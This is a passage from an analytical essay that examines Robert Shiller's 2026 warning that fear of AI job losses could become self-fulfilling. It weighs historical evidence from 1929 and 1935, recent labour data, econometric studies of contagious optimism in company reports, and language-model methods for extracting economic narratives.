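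Shiller returned to the subject on June 22, 2026, in a guest essay for the *New York Times*, which the *Salt Lake Tribune* reprinted as *We have to stop freaking out about A.I.* This time he does not tie the danger to a recession already under way. He accepts that AI could lower employment, but he does not necessarily blame the technology and worries more about the fear it is generating. People who expect the worst may decide against a big house, a private school or even having children, and millions of such decisions could help bring about what they fear. He mentions reports that fear of AI is already worsening a slow job market and contributing to record lows in consumer sentiment.

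One of his examples is the recession of 1957–58, which journalists called the "Automation Recession". They linked a fall in orders for manufacturing equipment to the growing interest in automated machines, and predicted widespread job losses. Years later, commentators described it as a fairly ordinary downturn. The essay treats this as a case of people blaming machines for a recession that had other causes, whereas the book makes the stronger claim that the fear may have caused the recession.

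The essay ends with an appeal to Silicon Valley's leaders, whom Shiller accuses of promoting negative stories about their own products. He writes that attention to a model's dangers may help them sell it, but that selling will be harder in a recession. He names no AI executives, but reporters added examples, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Fox Business' *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*, Amodei had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to as much as 20 percent, and later expressed uncertainty about the timing.

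Shiller's appeal to self-interest has a weakness. A company that makes an alarming forecast gets all of the attention, while the whole economy bears the losses from any recession. Each company could therefore agree with Shiller about the danger and still find it profitable to keep making such forecasts.

### What Romer argued about 1929

Shiller's essay relies on the economist Christina Romer for the claim that uncertainty can wreck an economy. He cites her in arguing that the stock market crash did not cause the Depression, and writes that it could not have, because only about 2 percent of American households owned shares. He says the decisive cause was a collapse in consumer spending, which Romer attributed to sudden uncertainty about future incomes.

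Romer (1990), in *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression*, argues that the 1929 stock market crash made people unsure what they would earn, so they put off buying durable goods. Few people owned shares, so lost wealth is unlikely to explain most of the fall in spending, but the crash could also alarm people who owned none.

Romer's evidence is more specific than anything Shiller offers about machines. Economic forecasters became less sure of their predictions after the crash. Spending on durable goods fell drastically in late 1929, while spending on perishable goods rose slightly. One would expect this from people waiting to see what happens, since a family can keep its old car for another year but must still buy food. Romer also finds that before the Second World War, production of consumer durables tended to be lower when the stock market was more volatile. In the working-paper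 version of *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression*, she dates the postponed purchases to late 1929 and much of 1930, so her argument is about how the Depression began, not why it lasted a decade.

Romer's paper supports the middle step of Shiller's argument, that uncertainty about income led people to postpone purchases. It doesn't support the idea that stories about machines caused the uncertainty in 1929. The paper fits Shiller's 2017 address better than his 2026 essay, because in the address he called the crash the first new narrative of the Depression.

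### Roosevelt's broadcast of April 1935

*Fireside Chats* (Pedemonte, 2020) provides the essay's most hopeful evidence. It studies the radio talk of April 28, 1935, one of the "fireside chats" in which President Franklin Roosevelt explained his policies in plain language. The study compares cities with different rates of radio ownership, which ranged from about 4 to 72 percent of households across the sample in the 1930 census. If the broadcast affected listeners, spending should have risen more in cities with more radios.

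No weekly figures for consumer spending exist for the period, so Pedemonte used bank debits, the money leaving bank accounts, in 271 cities. These move closely with department store sales. He compared the weeks before and after the talk, allowing for permanent differences between cities and for anything that affected a whole state at the same time. In cities where radio ownership was one standard deviation (about 15 percentage points) higher, bank debits rose about 3 to 3.6 percent more, which he estimates corresponds to roughly 2 percent more spending. The effect on total spending since the start of the year faded after about six months.

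Cities with more radios were also richer and had older populations, so Pedemonte checked whether these differences could explain the result. Home ownership, unemployment, the share of older people and newspaper circulation did not predict a similar rise. He also used woodland, which weakens radio signals, to isolate differences in radio ownership that were less related to wealth, and again found an effect. The journal version of *Fireside Chats* (Pedemonte 2024) keeps the main finding. The method only compares cities with each other, so it does not show how much the talk raised spending nationwide.

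Shiller presents the study as evidence that strong leadership can combat negativity. Pedemonte concludes more narrowly that the content of Roosevelt's talks mattered, and not just the experience of hearing him. Roosevelt's two fireside chats in 1934 mostly answered critics and defended existing policy, and neither affected spending. In April 1935 he promoted a large program of public jobs and the bill that became the Social Security Act, with unemployment insurance and old-age pensions. People who expected help if they lost their jobs had less need to save for that possibility.

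The policies might also have raised spending because the new programs needed a payroll tax, and in Pedemonte's model households that expect one buy durable goods before it takes effect. He says no clear test separates this effect from that of greater confidence. He also has no data for the most famous chat, in March 1933, because the banks were closed. Shiller emphasized that chat in his address. In it, Roosevelt asked people to stop withdrawing their money, and deposits flowed back once the banks reopened. A confident speaker can stop a bank run much more easily than job losses to machines, because a sound bank is safe as long as its depositors believe it is, while a machine can take over a job even if everyone believes the job is safe.

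### Fear and the economy in 2026

The first two steps of Shiller's chain are easy to find in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy*, reports a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. In a Pew survey, 16 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40 percent expected a negative one. These polls measure fear more directly than a word count does, but someone can expect fewer jobs in general without worrying about their own.

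The later steps are harder to see. Unemployment was 4.3 percent at the time of the essay, according to Fox Business, up from 4 percent in January 2025. Axios reported in November 2026 that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, a figure revised upward partly because of consumer spending and business investment in AI. Consumers may tell pollsters they are gloomy without cutting their spending, and if fear did hold spending back that summer, it was not enough to cause a slump.

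The growth figure also reflects an effect that Shiller's essay leaves out. The belief that AI will be powerful frightens some workers, but it also leads companies to build data centers, which adds to demand. The two effects could offset each other for years, as hopes for the internet seem to have outweighed fear of automation in the late 1990s. A fall in AI investment would be a better test of Shiller's argument, because the fear might remain after the spending fell.

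Evidence on young workers is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Roytburg also cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no significant change in the mix of occupations among the most exposed jobs since ChatGPT came out.

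This pattern does not look much like the one Shiller warns about. If frightened consumers were cutting back, the losses should be largest in businesses that sell things people can postpone buying, such as cars and furniture, regardless of what AI can do in those businesses. Losses concentrated in occupations exposed to AI suggest that AI is doing some of the work, or that employers expect it to do so soon. In the second case, a belief would still be causing job losses before the technology did, but the belief would be employers' optimism about AI, which reassuring the public would not change.

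Researchers could test this more directly by showing an alarming forecast to a random group of workers, then comparing their saving and spending with those of workers who had not seen it. This would rule out reverse causality for individuals, but it would not show how the effects add up across an economy.

### Should people stop warning about AI?

Asking executives to tone down their forecasts makes sense if the forecasts are exaggerated, but accurate forecasts are useful warnings. A student can choose a different course, a family can avoid a mortgage it may not be able to pay, and a government can prepare unemployment benefits. Some of the cautious spending that worries Shiller would then be sensible preparation, even if it hurts the economy when everyone does it at once. Since he accepts that AI could lower employment, he needs a way to distinguish a harmful story from a timely warning,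 but the essay does not give one.

In a hostile reply, *The EmpAIre Strikes Back*, the writer Edroso argues that working people would read Shiller's essay as telling them that they bring job losses on themselves. This is partly unfair, because Shiller criticizes technology leaders and does not ask workers to spend more. But the objection has some merit, because the theory treats a household's decision to save as the problem even though the household may have judged its own risks correctly.

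Edroso also discusses an earlier *New York Times* essay in which the computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar complaint about AI companies. Newport argued that if their leaders really believed their most extreme warnings, they would stop working on the technology, so they may be exaggerating to impress investors or recruits. The leaders may instead believe the risk is real, expect others to build the technology anyway, and want governments to prepare. In that case, asking them to be quiet would deprive people of information they need.

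### Confidence and insurance

Shiller's first remedy is confident leadership, but it failed in several of his own historical examples. Many Americans did not believe President Herbert Hoover and others who assured them that the Depression would soon be over. In 1930 the Chamber of Commerce in Washington, DC, launched a "Buy Now for Prosperity" campaign and asked clergymen to preach prosperity, but the Depression got worse. Shiller concedes that regular presidential radio talks since Ronald Reagan have not prevented recessions either. In the 2026 essay he expects little from Washington, remarking that Donald Trump is no Franklin Roosevelt.

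His other remedy, "livelihood insurance", is closer to what Roosevelt was offering in 1935. Shiller proposed it in *The New Financial Order* (2003) to protect people against a long-term fall in what their occupation pays. Ordinary unemployment insurance covers a limited period between jobs, but a translator or an accountant might worry about a skill losing its value permanently. Payments could depend on average income in the occupation instead of the individual's own earnings, so nobody would gain by working less.

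In his paper on job degradation, Shiller argues that people need to belong to a community that respects their contribution, so it matters that this is called insurance. A worker who claims after years of paying premiums is collecting something earned, whereas a handout might confirm the worker's fear of having become useless. Social Security worked in a similar way, since employees contributed toward their pensions.

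Livelihood insurance would directly address the second step of the chain by making future income less uncertain, whether or not the fear of AI was exaggerated. It would be hard to price, because insurers would have to estimate how likely AI is to reduce pay in each occupation, and forecasters disagree about that. If the pessimists were right, workers in many occupations could make claims at once. That might bankrupt a private insurer, so the government would probably have to guarantee the policies.

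## How economists have received and tested the method

Reviewers of Shiller's 2017 address and 2019 book mostly agreed that economists should pay more attention to the stories people tell. ProMarket highlighted his observation that none of the thousands of papers at that year's American Economic Association conference contained the words "meme" or "viral". In the IMF's *Book Review* (2020), the economist Jonathan Portes welcomed the call to borrow from epidemiology and other disciplines, and a review in Reason (2020) described the retelling of economic history as the best part of the book. There was less agreement that Shiller had shown that stories cause booms and slumps.

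Shiller writes that a cult of frugality in the 1930s helps explain why the Depression was so long and severe. He connects this cult with the fashion for blue jeans and jigsaw puzzles. Portes calls the explanation "a stretch, to say the least". He is just as doubtful that Arthur Laffer's napkin and Ronald Reagan's jokes set off public demand for tax cuts, or that George W. Bush's story about America after the September 11 attacks ended the 2001 recession. Portes asks why anyone should believe that the stories caused these events and not the reverse.

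The Cato Institute review adds that one can always find a narrative to fit the events. Shiller's constellations of narratives make this easier, because several stories often circulate at once and some would have opposite effects. A historian can cite stories about thrift if spending falls and stories about opportunity if it rises.

Others objected to Shiller's definition of a narrative. The blog post *Shiller’s Narratives* (2020) complains that he seems to count any concept as one. An explanation of why ice floats is not a story, and a ghost story may explain nothing. The Laffer curve is a diagram, and only the story of the dinner where Laffer supposedly drew it has characters and a plot. If every idea counts as a narrative, the claim that narratives move the economy means little more than that people act on their beliefs, which economists already knew.

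ProMarket, which is sympathetic to Shiller, calls the question of why some narratives are more contagious than others a "black box". One of its examples comes from economics. John Hicks proposed the IS-LM model in 1937, and Paul Samuelson proposed the multiplier-accelerator model in 1939. Mentions in books peaked around the 1960s for Samuelson's model but around the 1980s for Hicks's. No one in 1939 could have used the epidemic equations to predict which model would last longer.

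Shiller answers that the book is a call for research. He admits that he can give "no final proof of causality" and says economists must try to learn more. That is a fair defense of an early book on a subject, but it means his claims about particular recessions depend on work that nobody had done when he made them.

### A narrative as a claim about causes

Economists who wanted to measure narratives needed a narrower definition, and many now treat a narrative as a claim about what causes what. Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler draw it as a diagram with arrows. Roos and Reccius, in *Narratives in economics*, illustrate this with a story in which trade policy affects imports from China, which affect employment. The fear that AI will cut entry-level hiring could look like this:

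companies adopt AI → AI does junior employees' tasks → entry-level hiring falls

The diagram shows what someone believes and what they have left out. A person who blames high interest rates for the weak job market would draw different arrows, and a researcher could count how many people hold each view. In Eliaz and Spiegler's theory, each story comes with a policy, and people adopt the pair that gives them the most to look forward to. This suggests that the AI story would spread best alongside a remedy, such as limits on replacing staff. The theory is less useful for explaining the dread that worries Shiller, because dread gives people nothing to look forward to.

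The diagram also leaves out whatever makes the claim worth repeating, such as an anecdote about a graduate who applied for hundreds of jobs. Shiller's definition includes it but is much harder to apply consistently.

Some versions of the causal definition exclude forecasts. Andre, Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, who study how people explain inflation, define narratives as accounts of what has already happened. Their definition would cover "AI has cut entry-level hiring" but not "AI will cut entry-level hiring," even though the forecast may be what makes a family save more.

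Flynn and Sastry (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, reject the diagrams partly because their arrows can't form a loop. Shiller's self-fulfilling prophecy is such a loop. Economists can avoid this problem by dating each step, so that fear this year affects hiring next year. Flynn and Sastry also argue that a firm only needs to know whether demand will be high, not why. But the reason can matter to a household judging whether a loss of income is permanent.

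Roos and Reccius propose the term "collective economic narrative" for a story that helps people make sense of events, arises in a social context and suggests action to a group. Under this definition, the sentence "AI will cut entry-level hiring" is not a collective economic narrative by itself. It may suggest to students that they choose a different degree, and to managers that they not replace junior staff who leave. A word count would not distinguish between these two narratives.

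They make a similar criticism of Shiller's work on the word "sustainability". He thought its spread would lead people to spend less, but many Americans who use the word have green investment in mind, which means spending more. The drawback of their approach is that researchers must find out who is speaking and what else those people believe, which the text alone may not reveal. Their definition also assumes part of what Shiller needs to prove, because it excludes stories that suggest no action.

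### Do economic beliefs spread like a disease?

In *Epidemiological Expectations*, Carroll and Wang (2022) survey economic research that treats the spread of ideas like the spread of disease. They find surprisingly few papers that combine a mathematical account of how ideas pass between people, predictions about observable expectations, and an effect on an economic outcome such as prices or output.

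Shiller and John Pound published one of the first tests in 1989. They surveyed investors about how they had become interested in particular stocks, and used the answers to estimate an SIR model. The model's reproduction ratio, N × c/r, is the number of people one interested investor would recruit at the outset before losing interest. An epidemic needs a ratio above 1. The ratio was above 1 for both professional and individual investors, and high enough that nearly 85 percent or more of them would eventually become interested. But in 2021 Huang, Hwang and Lou estimated how financial news spreads between neighbors and got a ratio of only 0.3 to 0.4, which means the news would die out.

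Carroll and Wang conclude that the results depend heavily on what a study measures, even between two studies of stock trading. A ratio estimated for one kind of news is therefore a poor guide to the ratio for another, and neither study measures how contagious the fear of AI is.

The most convincing evidence that beliefs spread between people comes from Facebook data. Michael Bailey and colleagues found that people whose friends lived in distant cities where house prices had risen were more optimistic about housing in their own area and more likely to buy. Reverse causality is unlikely, since one person's plans to buy a house can hardly raise prices in a friend's city. The finding supports the idea that what people hear from others can affect even their largest purchases.

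Conversation is not always necessary, however. In Carroll's own model of inflation expectations, a fixed share of consumers picks up the professional forecast from the news in each period, and the rest keep their old view. If the share is λ, the average expectation is

new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × latest professional forecast

This is a broadcast model, with no person-to-person contagion. Carroll found some support for its prediction that expectations adjust faster when newspapers write more about inflation. If fear of AI spreads this way, it depends more on what forecasters say and how often the news repeats it than on what people tell each other.

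Carroll and Wang also describe "formidable obstacles" to turning Shiller's idea into a quantitative tool, including identifying the competing narratives and measuring how common each one is. When Shiller tried this in 2020, he picked six narratives for the United States, including "housing bubble", "strong economy" and "save more", but none about machines.

### Optimism in company reports

Mihir Desai's review in *Times Higher Education* asked whether Shiller's approach risked discarding the useful parts of standard economics along with the flawed ones. Flynn and Sastry avoid this by adding contagious beliefs to an otherwise standard model of the business cycle. They estimate the model using about 101,000 annual reports that US public companies filed with the financial regulator from 1995 to 2018. They count the positive and negative words in each report, using lists designed for financial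 documents, and call a company optimistic if the balance is above the median for the whole sample.

Employment at optimistic companies grew about 3.6 percentage points more than at pessimistic ones in the same industry and year, after allowing for permanent differences between companies. The optimism seems to have been unfounded rather than based on knowledge that good times were coming. Optimistic companies went on to have lower stock returns and falling profitability, and their sales forecasts were more likely to prove too high. Flynn and Sastry found a similar effect on hiring when they looked only at companies whose chief executive had died, fallen ill or retired voluntarily. Unfounded optimism therefore seems to affect hiring, which is good evidence that beliefs influence decisions.

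To estimate contagion, they use last year's data to predict whether a company will be optimistic this year:

chance of optimism = 0.21 × (own optimism) + 0.29 × (share of optimistic companies) + 0.80 × (economic growth) + a constant for each company

The second term measures contagion. If the share of optimistic companies rises by 10 percentage points, each company is 2.9 points more likely to be optimistic the following year. The third term accounts for the state of the economy, because people also become more hopeful when it is doing well, which could look like contagion.

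The 0.29 estimate is based on only about two dozen years of data. When Flynn and Sastry allow for shocks that hit all companies in the same year, its standard error roughly triples to 0.18, and it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate within industries, 0.28, is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.04 or 0.05 by any of their methods.

Flynn and Sastry's best-known result is that falling optimism accounts for 32 percent of the output lost in the recession of the early 2000s and 18 percent of the loss in 2007–9. They multiply the effect on hiring at individual companies by 1.96 to estimate the effect on the whole economy, because companies that hire more also create demand for others. With a multiplier of 1.33, which matches empirical estimates by Becko, Flynn and Patterson, the shares fall to about 22 and 12 percent. If people are less willing to work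 as they get richer, the shares fall to 9 and 5 percent.

These shares cover the whole fall in optimism, including any part that the weak economy caused, so they don't show how much of each recession a story started. When the model leaves out changes in mood unrelated to the economy, optimism explains 5 percent of the variation in output, compared with 19 percent in the full version. It explains 4 percent if the model keeps those changes but optimism does not persist or spread.

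The main measure is also a measure of tone, and a company can sound cheerful without telling any story. In an article for the IMF (2025), Sastry writes that the results are consistent with the idea that stories of technological optimism fueled the dot-com bubble. He also writes that stories of "collapse and despair" led to the crash. The first claim is cautious enough, but the second goes further than the evidence, because counting positive and negative words can't show which story managers believed.

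Another study, *Granular Sentiments* by Jamilov and colleagues, casts doubt on the SIR model's assumption that everyone mixes with everyone. It finds that the average mood of about 50 companies can account for over half of the variation in US sentiment and output. Those companies may influence other companies, or they may just be unusually good indicators of where the economy is heading.

### The machine stories in the same reports

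Flynn and Sastry also measured nine narratives from Shiller's book, including the two about machines. For each narrative, they found the 100 words that best distinguish his chapter from company reports, and checked how often each company used them. They then used a statistical procedure to select eight of these narratives, and 30 topics that a computer had found in the reports, that helped predict optimism.

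"Automation and AI" had the lowest contagion estimate of the 38 narratives, at 0.15. "Labor-Saving Machines" was third lowest, at 0.28, and the median was about 0.65. Taken at face value, these estimates count against the idea that fear of machines is especially contagious.

However, the word lists are too crude to support that conclusion. The most common words on the automation list include "appear", "question", "people" and "answer", which reflect Shiller's writing style more than the topic of machines. The gold standard scored highest on a combined measure of a narrative's tendency to go viral, although few American companies are likely to have worried about it after 1995.

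Company reports are also the wrong place to look for workers' fears. Companies that used the automation words were slightly more likely to be optimistic, perhaps because a machine that threatens workers' jobs may save the company money. Flynn and Sastry leave household narratives for future research, and their data end years before the current wave of worry about AI.

### Experiments and language models

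Experiments can deal with reverse causality more directly. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* reports that Andre and colleagues asked thousands of US households why inflation had recently risen. Experts mostly blamed factors that raised demand, such as government spending and low interest rates, while households gave more varied answers and often blamed supply problems or political mismanagement. The researchers also showed media narratives to randomly chosen people, and this changed their beliefs. Because the exposure was random, people's beliefs cannot have determined which narratives they saw. The result does not show whether the narratives also changed people's spending.

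Outside the laboratory, researchers can usually find only correlations. Macaulay and Song (2022), in *Narrative-Driven Fluctuations in Sentiment*, studied news coverage of the US yield curve inversion. Long-term interest rates had fallen below short-term ones, which many people regard as a warning of recession. Twitter users exposed to the story that a recession was imminent expressed more pessimism, but this may be partly because people who are already gloomy choose gloomier news.

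Other studies test whether narratives predict the economy. *An Algorithmic Framework for Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026) reports several in which measures of narratives forecast prices or economic trends better than traditional indicators, and treats this as strong evidence that narratives are more than a by-product of economic conditions. But a by-product could also be useful for forecasting. If managers write gloomily because they see orders falling before the drop appears in official statistics, their words will predict a slump without having helped cause it.

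Most of these measures rely on counting words or sorting texts by topic, and large language models can do better. In *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora*, Schmidt, Lange and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o detailed instructions for finding narratives in *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Times* articles about inflation. The model had to extract statements of the form "A causes B", where A and B are both events. "Inflation is on the rise" counts as an event, but "high prices" does not, because nothing happens. They compared the model's answers with those that three trained experts had agreed on.

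GPT-4o found valid narratives but did worse than the experts on complicated articles. The experts also differed notably from one another, so there was no single correct answer for the model to match. Language models have done better on simpler tasks. Schmidt and colleagues cite a study in which they agreed with experts 95 percent of the time about British election statements. But in another study, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, found narratives in most texts, even when there were none. Newer models are much more capable than these, but experts would still disagree about what counts as a narrative.

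This method fixes the most obvious fault of Shiller's counts. When an article mentions both robots and jobs, a language model can check whether the writer says that robots destroy jobs, create them or have nothing to do with them. It can also recognize the fear that machines will take jobs in an article that never uses the usual phrase.

Schmidt and colleagues note that inflation narratives have attracted more research than labor market narratives, partly because central banks want to influence what people expect. The same method could track when newspapers blame AI, interest rates or something else for weak hiring, and whether they are reporting job losses or predicting them. Researchers would still need surveys or experiments to find out whether readers believed these explanations and spent less as a result.
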